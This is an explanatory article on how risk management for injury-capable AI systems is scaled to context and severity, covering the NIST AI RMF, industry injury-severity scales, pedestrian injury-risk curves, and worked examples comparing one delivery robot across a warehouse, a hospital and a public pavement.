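# How risk management is scaled to context and severity for AI systems that could injure people

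## What does it mean to scale risk management to context and severity?

Risk management for AI systems means finding out how a system could cause harm, estimating how likely and serious that harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. This takes engineers' time, test data and money, and no organisation can put the same effort into every system it builds or buys. Scaling risk management to context and severity means matching the effort to who uses the system, where and for what purpose, and to how badly it could hurt someone.

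An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. Suppose one that detects people misses one person in every thousand. One company uses it in a phone app that sorts holiday photographs. A user with 10,000 pictures of friends and family will find about ten missing from the "people" folder and can add them by hand. Another company uses the same classifier on a driverless warehouse truck, where it has to stop the truck when someone walks in front. If workers cross the truck's path 200 times a day and the classifier checks one image per crossing, it will miss a worker about once every five days, though most of those workers will probably get out of the way in time.

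The photo app and the truck use the same software and have the same error rate, but they need different amounts of risk management. Weeks of testing in bad light, a second sensor and a separate emergency stop would be wasted on the app, where a quick check on a few thousand snapshots is enough. The truck's maker would learn very little from that check about how the software performs when a worker is crouching in a dim aisle.

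### The basic terms

Harm is injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a condition or system behaviour that could lead to harm. On the warehouse truck, the missed detection is a failure, the truck rolling on towards a worker is the hazard, and a crushed foot is the harm. A missed detection creates no hazard while the truck stands still, and bad brakes make the truck hazardous even if its detector is perfect.

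Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, from a bruise to a death. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. Risk combines the two. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guidance document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, risk is a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST gives no formula for the combination. The simplest is a product:

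risk = likelihood × severity

If a bruise counts as 1 and a death as 10,000, a fault that bruises someone 100 times a year scores 100 a year, while a fault that kills someone once in 200 years scores 50. The bruising fault then ranks as the bigger problem. If a death counts as 50,000 instead, the fatal fault scores 250 and ranks first. Someone has to choose that weight, because it can't be measured.

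Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. A second sensor on the truck would reduce the number of workers it fails to detect, but not to zero. Risk tolerance is how much residual risk an organisation or a society is ready to bear. NIST describes it as an organisation's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". That definition is slightly awkward for risks of injury, because the company that runs the truck sets the tolerance but the worker in the aisle is the one who gets hit. NIST recognises that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, and that the people a system may harm are not always its users.

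NIST also defines "harm" more broadly than safety engineers usually need. It includes harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. Injury to people is one of these harms, and the framework covers it in a short separate section.

### The NIST framework

Congress asked NIST for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government worked on it with NIST over 18 months, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the introductory page on NIST's website. The framework is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for every sector and every kind of use, so the same text has to cover both a bank's fraud detector and a car's braking system.

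The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the organisation, including who answers for which decisions and how it decides how much risk management a system needs. Map establishes the context. For the warehouse truck, that would mean writing down who walks the aisles, in what light and how close to the truck, and then using incident reports, past uses of similar systems and other data to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact. By the end of this step, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

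The Measure function covers testing. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes under each function, measurement starts with the most significant risks. Under one outcome that bears directly on injury, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. For example, a truck fails safely if it slows to a halt when its camera gets dirty. The Manage function covers the response to risks. The organisation prioritises risks by their impact, their likelihood and the resources available, and may reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It documents the risks that remain and gives named people the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that does not work as intended.

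NIST states that these actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may apply all of the outcomes or select some, according to their resources and capabilities. Selecting outcomes is a form of scaling, but a company can base this choice on its budget rather than on how dangerous its product is.

### What section 3.2 asks for

Section 3.2 of the framework, "Safe", opens with a definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international technical specification. By that definition, a safe system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Because the definition covers danger as well as actual harm, a truck that drives at a worker fails it even if the worker steps aside in time. Safety also holds only under the conditions someone has defined, so showing that the truck is safe in a lit warehouse does not show that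 it is safe in the loading yard at night.

NIST then names four things that make operation safer: responsible design, development and deployment practices; clear information for deployers; responsible decisions by deployers and users; and documentation of risks that draws on evidence from real incidents. Only the first is wholly an engineering matter, because the others depend on what people know about the system and how they use it.

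NIST says that different types of safety risk "may require" approaches tailored to context and to the severity of the potential risks. It is firmer about risks that could kill or seriously injure someone, which call for "the most urgent prioritization and most thorough risk management process." This requirement sets no minimum likelihood. Almost anything with a motor, and a good deal of software that gives medical advice, could kill someone under some chain of events, and giving all of these risks top priority would leave no way to rank them. An organisation that applies the rule has to decide for itself how remote a possibility it may set aside.

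NIST writes that starting safety work "as early as possible with planning and design" can prevent the failures and conditions that make a system dangerous. In the warehouse, a planner can route the truck behind a fence, where nobody crosses its path, if the shelves aren't up yet. Once they are, the remaining choices are a better detector, a slower truck or another sensor. The claim is plausible, but section 3.2 has no data to support it. In a caption elsewhere in the framework, NIST writes slightly more cautiously that risk management "ideally" begins at the planning and design stage.

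The section also lists other practical measures, including rigorous simulation, testing in the setting where the system will work, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down or have a person step in. It ends by saying that AI safety work should take its cues from fields such as transportation and healthcare, and should align with existing guidelines and standards for the sector or application. Much of the practical detail of scaling is found in those fields, for instance in integrity levels, which are grades that set how dependable a safety function must be.

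### Ranking risks, and stopping

Section 1.2.3 of the framework covers priorities for every kind of AI risk. It repeats the phrase about the most urgent prioritisation and most thorough process almost word for word, but applies it to the risks that the organisation itself "determines to be highest" within a given context of use. Since NIST defines risk as probability combined with magnitude, a rare fatal fault need not come first under this rule. In the example with the bruises, a company that weighs a death at 10,000 would start with the bruises under section 1.2.3 and with the fatal fault under section 3.2. NIST does not reconcile the two passages. Section 3.2 is more specific, so the natural reading is that it governs where people could die, but a company could argue otherwise.

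Ranking risks "within a given context of use" requires knowledge of both the model and the setting, such as the warehouse, and the developer and deployer each have only part of that knowledge. The firm that trained the image classifier may have sold it to both the app maker and the truck maker, and NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems. Deployers, in turn, may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered.

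NIST also suggests a rough way to set initial priorities. Systems whose outputs affect people, directly or indirectly, may deserve higher priority. Systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data, such as readings from the physical environment, may deserve lower priority. The warehouse truck's detector could mistakenly be given low priority on this basis, because it sends its output only to a brake controller. But NIST adds that systems that do not face people can still have "downstream safety or social implications" and need regular assessment.

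Section 1.2.3 sets upper and lower limits on the effort put into managing risk. NIST argues that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive" because some incidents and failures are unavoidable, and an organisation that expects otherwise wastes scarce resources and prioritises its risks badly. This argument is sound for total risk, but it doesn't justify leaving a particular hazard in place when it can be removed, as the fence around the truck's route would do.

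When a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, NIST's framework says the organisation should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner" until it can sufficiently control the risks. Stopping safely matters because switching off the detector while leaving the truck running would make matters worse. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are occurring, and catastrophic risks. In the first two, people are already being hurt or are about to be, which is late to stop. The framework also has the organisation decide earlier, at the end of mapping and again under manage, whether development or deployment should proceed. But the stopping rule is a recommendation in a voluntary document, and the organisation that wants to ship the product also judges whether the risk is acceptable.

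### What the framework leaves open

The framework has no severity scale, so it doesn't settle whether a broken wrist counts as a "serious injury". NIST states that the framework can help to prioritise risk but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The framework also doesn't specify what a "most thorough" process involves, such as how many hours of testing the truck needs or whether an outside engineer should check the results. Two truck makers could both follow it in good faith, even if one ran a year of trials with independent review and the other ran two weeks of tests on its own premises.

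It is reasonable for NIST not to set a risk tolerance, since its document covers all sectors and one number could hardly suit both car brakes and fraud detectors. NIST tells organisations to follow the criteria that their regulators, industries and professions have already established, and to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves only where no such guidelines exist. But new kinds of AI product tend to appear where guidelines are missing. NIST partly acknowledges this problem, saying that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings until there is a settled way to specify tolerances.

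Sector regulators can fill in some of the detail. In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gives its examiners an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). Controls could be stronger where a failure could have worse consequences, and the sophistication of the technology matters less. For example, a simple rule-following program with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The stakes in banking are mostly financial, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems that could injure people.

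### The 2026 draft and the term "SI"

The bank regulator's document hardly uses the words "artificial intelligence". Like other recent US government publications, it uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. The change began with an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in their websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it also covers systems such as photo sorters. In the technology industry, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities.

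Usage is still mixed. In a bulletin of 9 November 2026 about attacks on machine learning, NIST (2026) used the term "SI systems" throughout. But NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency has since retitled, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft successor to that framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). None of those subjects comes up in section 1.2.3 or 3.2 of version 1.0.

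## How is the severity of an injury graded?

NIST's framework doesn't settle whether a broken wrist is a "serious injury", so engineers use their own industries' severity scales, which classify it differently. The US military's scale puts it in the third most severe of four categories if the injured worker misses a few days of work and recovers. The road-vehicle standard classifies it as a moderate injury. Under the standard for medical-device software, it is serious if a surgeon has to pin the bone to save the use of the hand.

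### The main scales

The military scale comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, which covers all kinds of hardware and software. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the online defence purchasing guide AcqNotes, includes artificial intelligence among the sources of hazards that engineers must assess. The road-vehicle scale comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for failures in vehicle electronics. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) used it to grade failures in automated city buses. The civil aviation scale has five categories, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists it beside the other two. The aviation wording below follows US and European guidance for large aeroplanes.

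| Scale | Grade | Injury to people |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability |
| | Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or occupational illness that may put at least three people in hospital |
| | Marginal (3) | Injury or occupational illness that costs at least one working day |
| | Negligible (4) | Injury or occupational illness that costs no working day |
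| ISO 26262 | S0 | No injuries |
| | S1 | Light or moderate injuries |
| | S2 | Severe injuries, including life-threatening ones that the person will probably survive |
| | S3 | Injuries that kill the person or that the person may well not survive |
| Civil aviation | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
| | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a relatively small number of occupants other than the flight crew |
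| | Major | Physical distress to passengers or cabin crew, possibly with injuries |
| | Minor | Some physical discomfort to passengers or cabin crew |
| | No safety effect | None |

The military and aviation scales also cover things other than injury. A drone crash that hurts nobody is rated catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E if it costs $10 million. In aviation, a failure can be rated hazardous because it overloads the pilots, even if nobody is hurt.

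IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, divides injuries into serious and lesser ones. An injury or illness is serious if it directly or indirectly threatens life, if it causes permanent impairment or damage to the body, or if it needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. Software is in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, and in class B if it could contribute only to lesser injury. The classes depend on more than severity, because the manufacturer first takes account of safeguards outside the software. If those safeguards make the risk acceptable, the software is in class A.

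### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

Because people can disagree about whether an injury is "severe", ISO 26262 ties its severity classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which trauma researchers use to rate individual injuries, mainly by their threat to life. The AIS levels are 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximal, beyond current treatment). A simple wrist fracture is usually a 2 and a broken thigh bone a 3. For someone with several injuries, researchers often use the highest rating, called the Maximum AIS or MAIS. "MAIS 3+" means the worst injury is at least serious.

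A car maker has to choose a severity class before anyone gets hurt, so the classes are based on probabilities. A collision is at least S1 if it has a 10% chance of causing any injury on the scale. It is S2 if the chance of a MAIS 3+ injury exceeds 10%, and S3 if the chance of a level 5 or 6 injury exceeds 10%.

This makes S1 a broad class that includes both bruises and broken wrists. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the driverless-car company Waymo graded its real and simulated collisions and found none in S2 or S3. It split S1 further by whether the crash was severe enough to set off an airbag in any of the vehicles. Eight collisions met that threshold, five of them simulated.

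### From a collision to a grade

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The car can brake at 8 m/s², which stops it in about 7.7 metres. If its software takes too long to detect the pedestrian, the car will still be moving when it reaches them:

impact speed² = 11.1² − 2 × 8 × (20 − 11.1 × delay)

The engineer then needs an injury-risk curve, which gives the probability of a given injury at each impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted such curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front end at the sample averages, their formula for a serious or fatal injury reduces to:

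probability = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (speed − 42.79)))

Here the speed is in km/h. The two formulas together give these results:

| Delay before braking | Impact speed | Chance of serious or fatal injury | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 seconds | Car stops just short | 0% | S0 |
| 1.3 seconds | 21 km/h | 8% | S1 |
| 1.5 seconds | 30 km/h | 17% | S2 |
| No braking | 40 km/h | 33% | S2 |

The line between S1 and S2 falls at 24 km/h. The exact start of S3 is uncertain because the study has no curve for critical injuries, but at 50 km/h the chance of death alone reaches 10%, which is enough for S3. Monfort and Mueller note that researchers commonly use the same 10% threshold to define a "safe" impact speed, although one in ten pedestrians hit at that speed would suffer a serious injury or die.

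The grade also depends on the age of the person hit and the height of the vehicle's front end. The same formula gives a 75-year-old hit at 21 km/h about an 18% chance of serious injury, which moves the collision from S1 to S2. At 56 km/h, the chance is 52% with a front end as high as the median car's and 90% with one as high as the median pickup's. The researchers excluded children because vehicle height affects shorter people differently, so an engineer working on a school bus route would need another source. Minor collisions often go unreported, which left too many severe cases in the crash data, so the researchers reweighted it to match national statistics.

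For people inside a vehicle, grading usually starts with delta-v, the change in the vehicle's speed during the crash. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) explains that delta-v accounts for the vehicles' masses. The paper also shows that a fitted curve can be unreliable over part of its range. Above 85 km/h, the curve for injuries of any kind is inconsistent with the curves for worse injuries, so the researchers did not rely on it there.

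Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, worked backwards from injury classes to software errors. They modelled a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h and should brake gently to a stop. Lapses in braking that add up to less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, because the car can brake harder afterwards. A lapse of 3.57 seconds or more can cause an S3 crash for belted people in the front seats. Developers of an object detector can use these limits to determine how long it may fail to detect an obstacle.

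To be cautious, Czarnecki and Kuwajima set delta-v equal to the impact speed, although it is only about half the impact speed when the two vehicles weigh the same. With half the delta-v, an impact at 36 km/h would be S0 in their table instead of S2.

### Contact with a robot

A robot arm that works beside people usually moves slowly, and its designers try to prevent any painful contact. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification for such robots, ISO/TS 15066, which sets limits on force, pressure and energy for human contact. If the arm presses a person against something, the force limit is 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. The limit doubles for a brief blow to the chest but not for one to the face.

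The pressure limit is needed because a sharp corner can do damage with little force. The limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre. An arm that pushes with 100 newtons through a pad of 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If it pushes equally hard with a metal corner of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 200, which exceeds the limit. Before anyone works near the arm, engineers can check that it stays within both the force and pressure limits by driving it into a sensor mounted on a spring.

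The pressure limits come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they are set below the level that causes injury and don't grade severity. An arm that exceeds them might cause a bruise or a fracture, and the engineer needs one of the other scales to grade the result.

### The worst credible outcome or the most likely one

According to the Monfort and Mueller formulas, an average pedestrian struck at 30 km/h has a 59% chance of minor injuries at most, a 17% chance of serious or fatal injury, and a 0.8% chance of dying. On the military scale, an engineer would grade this as marginal or negligible based on the most likely outcome, a minor injury, but as catastrophic based on the worst credible outcome, death. MIL-STD-882E suggests using the worst credible outcome, because its categories list what a mishap "could result in". ISO 26262's 10% rule gives a grade between these two,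 S2.

Some researchers use a threshold much higher than 10%. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for the safety of perception software in automated cars, gives a collision its highest severity when the probability of death is at least 50%. The American pedestrians would reach that probability when hit at 68 km/h.

In 1,000 collisions at 30 km/h, about eight people would die and roughly 160 more would be seriously injured. A severity grade based on the most likely outcome does not reflect these deaths and serious injuries, while a grade based on the worst outcome puts the hazard in the same category as one that is always fatal.

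Grading a hazard by its worst credible outcome can also lead to a mistake when the engineer combines severity with likelihood. If the engineer uses the probability of a collision instead of the probability of a death, the risk comes out more than a hundred times too high. The better method is to grade each possible outcome separately, with its own probability. MIL-STD-882E permits this, since it allows for more than one potential mishap per hazard. But the method needs injury data, which the makers of a new kind of product rarely have. Until they do, grading by the worst credible outcome is safer, because it ensures that possible deaths are considered.

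### Delayed and psychological harm

If a program that reads chest scans misses a small tumour and a doctor finds it eight months later, AIS can't grade the harm, because it rates physical trauma, not disease. The medical-device definition fits better because it covers illness and indirect threats to life.

But the severity depends on what the delay changed. The error was fatal if the tumour was curable at the first scan and incurable at the second, but did little harm if the tumour hardly grew. To estimate the probability of each outcome, an engineer would need data on how survival falls with each month of delay, the equivalent of the pedestrian curve. The worst credible outcome is still death, so the software belongs in class C unless an outside safeguard, such as a radiologist who reads every scan independently, makes the risk acceptable.

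Psychological injury fits the scales less well. ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage of persons", as summarized in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and AIS has no level for psychological trauma without a physical injury. Researchers often exclude it too. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of automatic braking, grades crashes by physical injury alone and counts an injury as severe if it needs a hospital stay. It would not count a passenger as injured if they escaped a fatal crash physically unhurt but couldn't get into a car for a year.

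An assessor using the military scale can count some of this harm as lost working days, if they accept the condition as an injury or occupational illness. That works for an employee but not for a child or a pensioner. It also works only after the event, because engineers have no measurement that predicts psychological trauma the way impact speed predicts physical injury. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot contributes to self-harm. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) treats psychological safety as something to assess separately.

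### Counting the victims

ISO 26262 defines severity as the extent of harm to "one or more individuals", so the number of people makes no difference. This matters for buses, where passengers stand and wear no seat belts. If an automated bus brakes too hard and passengers fall and bruise themselves, the event is S1 whether 30 people are bruised or one. A fatal crash is S3 whether it kills 30 people or a single cyclist. Severity under IEC 62304 doesn't depend on the number of victims either.

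MIL-STD-882E counts victims directly in one place, the boundary between marginal and critical. An accident that puts two workers in hospital is marginal if both recover fully, but a third patient makes it critical. One death and a hundred deaths are both catastrophic, the highest grade. The number of victims can also affect the grade through cost, because the standard includes the cost of injuries in monetary loss. If a leak sends 200 people for check-ups at $600 each and nobody misses work, the $120,000 bill raises the accident from negligible to marginal.

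Small injuries from separate accidents do not add up in this way. If a warehouse robot bruises one worker a day, each accident is still graded negligible, and the number of accidents affects only the likelihood rating. In the military standard's risk table, a frequent negligible injury has the same "medium" risk level as an improbable death.

Of these scales, aviation's gives the most weight to the number of deaths, separating multiple deaths from a few. A failure that kills one passenger can be rated hazardous in an airliner but is catastrophic in a military vehicle. A supplier that sells the same software to both industries therefore can't reuse the severity label from one safety file in the other. Neither scale distinguishes ten deaths from a thousand, although the mass-casualty thresholds that some AI laboratories use are meant to.

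## How does context change the danger of the same AI system?

A severity grade covers how bad an injury would be, but how often injuries happen depends heavily on where a system works and who is nearby. Suppose a company sells the same delivery robot to a fenced warehouse, a hospital and a shop that delivers along public pavements. The robot weighs 100 kilograms, moves at walking pace and stops when its person detector, a program trained on labelled images, detects someone ahead. The detector misses one person in a thousand at all three sites, yet the robot could seriously injure about one person a year in the hospital and almost nobody in the warehouse.

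The difference comes from exposure, controllability, the vulnerability of the people nearby, the authority given to the system, and its operating conditions.

### Exposure and controllability

Exposure is how often people are in a situation where a failure could hurt them. For the robot, it is the number of people who step into its path each hour. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, grades exposure from E0 to E4. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers can look up many driving situations in industry tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, each class differs from the next by about a factor of ten, so one might cover situations that take up less than 1% of driving time and the next 1% to 10%. The right class also depends on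 the place, since a driver is much more likely to meet black ice on a bridge in Manitoba than in Florida. The robot's maker has no industry table for hospital corridors and would have to count people there, including at night and during visiting hours.

Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm once the system has failed. ISO 26262 grades it from C0, where almost anyone could cope, to C3. The grade is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. The definition quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) covers all the "persons involved" and allows for outside help, so a nurse who pulls a patient out of a robot's way adds to controllability.

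Engineers usually ask what an average driver could do, which doesn't work for a vehicle without a driver. EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work* reports that such vehicles always get the worst grade, C3. That is cautious, but it gives the same grade to a vehicle with an excellent backup system and one with none. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead measuring how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup and reach a safe state in time, and how well people nearby can anticipate its movements before they have to commit to their own.

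Shinde and colleagues grade the backup from T0 (best) to T3 (worst), and compare the grade that engineers claim from the design with the grade that tests support in a particular place. If the tested grade is at least two grades worse, the claim is invalid there unless the maker changes the design or the operating conditions. The delivery robot's backup stops it, which is safe in a warehouse aisle. But in a hospital corridor a stopped robot could block a resuscitation team, and on a pavement route it could end up in the middle of a side street. The proposal is useful because it exposes such differences, but it sets no fixed pass marks for the grades, so one company's T1 may not match another's.

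### Vulnerability, authority and operating conditions

Vulnerability is how badly the same contact would hurt a particular person. Engineers estimate it from injury data for that person's group. Monfort and Mueller's crash data, for example, showed higher risks for older pedestrians. A robot moving at walking pace is more likely to knock people over than to crush them, so hospital records of falls would be better than crash data for estimating how badly it would hurt them.

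Authority is what a system can do without anyone's approval. It separated the photo app from the warehouse truck, and Feng and colleagues make the same point about perception models in general. To assess authority, an engineer lists every command the system can give and what could stop each one from hurting someone. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes one such limit in a study of automated lane centring. Capping the steering force, for example at 3 newton-metres, can let the driver overpower the system by hand. The cap improves controllability but may leave the system too weak to follow sharper bends.

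The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy in its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). Non-autonomous software only helps a person decide. Supervised software acts without approval while a person watches and can step in. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone in some cases, and autonomous software acts alone in all of them. Conditional autonomy can look safer than it is. For example, if a program files the scans it classifies as normal and sends only the abnormal ones to a doctor, the doctor can correct false alarms but never sees the tumours the program missed.

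Operating conditions are the places, speeds, weather, users and tasks a system is designed for. Narrow conditions make analysis easier. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) assesses a driverless vehicle that works only at roadworks on motorway hard shoulders, so the analysis could leave out most of the situations a driverless taxi would meet.

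Conditions can also cause failures in a system that has no fault. A person detector may work exactly as designed and still miss people against low sun. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima handle this by multiplying two probabilities:

P(hazardous scenario) = P(conditions) × P(hazardous behaviour, given those conditions)

An engineer can do this for each set of conditions and add up the results.

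### One robot in three places

A dangerous encounter here means that someone is in the robot's path and the detector misses them. The expected numbers are:

dangerous encounters per year = hours of operation × people in the path per hour × miss rate

collisions per year = dangerous encounters × share of people who fail to get clear

The figures below are illustrative. The robot runs for 3,000 hours a year at each site, ten hours a day for 300 days.

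| | Fenced warehouse | Hospital corridor | Public pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the path per hour | 0.01 | 20 | 60 |
| Miss rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous encounters per year | 0.03 | 60 | 180 |
| Share who fail to get clear | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Collisions per year | 0.0015 | 12 | 18 |
| Share of collisions causing serious injury | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Serious injuries per year | 0.00003 | 1.2 | 0.72 |

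The pavement has 6,000 times as many dangerous encounters as the warehouse, where only the occasional technician goes inside the fence. It also has more collisions than the hospital, but the hospital has more serious injuries because its patients are slower to move and more likely to break a hip when they fall. A company that compared the sites only by how busy they are would put its best safety work on the pavement rather than in the hospital.

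A better detector would reduce all of these numbers but leave the ratios between the sites unchanged. For collisions to be as rare in the hospital as in the warehouse, the detector could miss only one person in eight million. It would probably be easier to make fewer trips during visiting hours, lower the speed or use a separate service corridor.

The calculation assumes that the detector misses everyone equally often. Suppose one in eight people in the corridor uses a wheelchair or crutches, and 90% of them can't get out of the way, compared with 10% of everyone else. The average is still the 20% in the table. If the training images contained few wheelchairs, half of the 60 misses might fall on this group. The overall miss rate would still be one in 1,000, but collisions would rise from 12 to 30 a year. So the average miss rate alone is not enough to judge the robot's safety in a hospital.

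The miss rate is also likely to change outdoors. If 10% of the encounters on the pavement happen in rain or low sun, and the detector misses one person in 50 in those conditions, dangerous encounters rise from 180 to 522 a year and serious injuries from 0.72 to about 2.1, which makes the pavement more dangerous than the hospital.

### The medical-software matrix

Medical regulators often can't do this kind of calculation. There is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and IMDRF suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the risk from the other factors. Its earlier framework, *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), leaves probability out. It grades software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role the software's output plays in care. The categories run from I, with the least potential impact on patients or public health,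 to IV, with the greatest.

| Patient's situation | Output informs management | Output drives management | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

A situation is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a serious situation, errors could lead to unnecessary procedures or lasting damage, but there is usually more time to notice them. Output that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Output that drives management helps a clinician diagnose, treat or choose the next step. Output that informs management does not lead to prompt action.

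An algorithm that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous is in category IV if a clinic uses its answer as the diagnosis. It is in category III if a dermatologist also examines the mole and uses the answer as one piece of evidence. IMDRF gives an example of skin-lesion software for each of these uses. The lower category is reasonable only if the dermatologist forms a separate opinion. IMDRF warns that users can come to rely too much on software over time, and a dermatologist who always agrees with the algorithm is in effect using it to diagnose.

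Who uses the software, and on whom, can also change how the situation is classified. Fragile patients, such as children, are one sign of a critical situation. If untrained users rely on the software in a serious situation without specialist support, IMDRF treats the situation as critical.

The matrix has a weakness: it grades the patient's condition and the software's role, but not the harm a wrong answer could do. In IMDRF's own examples, a program that plays sounds to treat tinnitus is in category III, while one that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes is in the lower category II, because it only aids treatment and diabetes isn't normally time-critical. But a large insulin overdose can kill within hours. If patients used the insulin calculator without specialist support, the rule about untrained users would raise it only to category III, the same as the tinnitus program.

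The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, reproduces the matrix on its website. IMDRF never meant the matrix to replace national classifications. Its 2025 document adds detail about context and treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts as distinct devices. In one of its examples, software that relieves pain could pose a higher risk to arthritis patients who can't take other pain relief than to chemotherapy patients who use it alongside medication, because the arthritis patients have no alternative if the software doesn't work.

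### Who knows the context

The robot's maker and the hospital each know only part of the context, so each has to give the other information that a sales contract may not cover.

| | The developer tells the deployer | The deployer tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| People | Miss rates for people who are standing, sitting, lying down or using a wheelchair | How many people cross the route each hour, and how many can't move quickly |
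| Surroundings | The lighting, floors and weather in the tests | Dark corners, shiny floors and planned building work |
| Authority | Top speed, stopping distance and what happens when a sensor fails | Where the robot can stop safely, and who can override it |
| Changes | What each software update alters | New routes and users, and every collision or near miss |

For medical software, IMDRF recommends an intended-use statement that covers the purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, inputs and outputs, when not to use the product, and how the outputs fit into care. A similar statement for the robot's detector might limit its use to indoor corridors with a stated minimum light level, a top speed of one metre per second, and upright people. The hospital would then know that it needs another safeguard for patients who have fallen.

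Developers can misuse statements of intended use. A company could reduce its obligations by excluding wheelchair users from the intended use of a hospital robot, even though the robot will obviously encounter them. IMDRF addresses this by asking manufacturers to match their development process to reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended purpose. Deployers also have a reason to say little about their patients, since an honest count of frail patients might rule out a robot they want to buy.

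### NIST's profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has started to adapt its general framework for operators of critical infrastructure. *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (ANSI, 2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published by NIST on 7 April, describes a planned "profile", a version of the framework for a particular setting. The profile would suggest risk management practices to operators and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. In many cases, only the operator knows what else depends on a pump or a signal.

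The note lists needs that matter less in an office program, including predictable behaviour, safe failure and gradual rather than sudden loss of performance. It also mentions old equipment, sites that are far apart and limited resources. For robots and vehicles, Sheh and Stanley suggest several types of sensor, redundant safety systems and a predictable controller that takes over when something fails. For plant monitoring, they suggest checking whether the surroundings have moved outside the range in which engineers verified the system.

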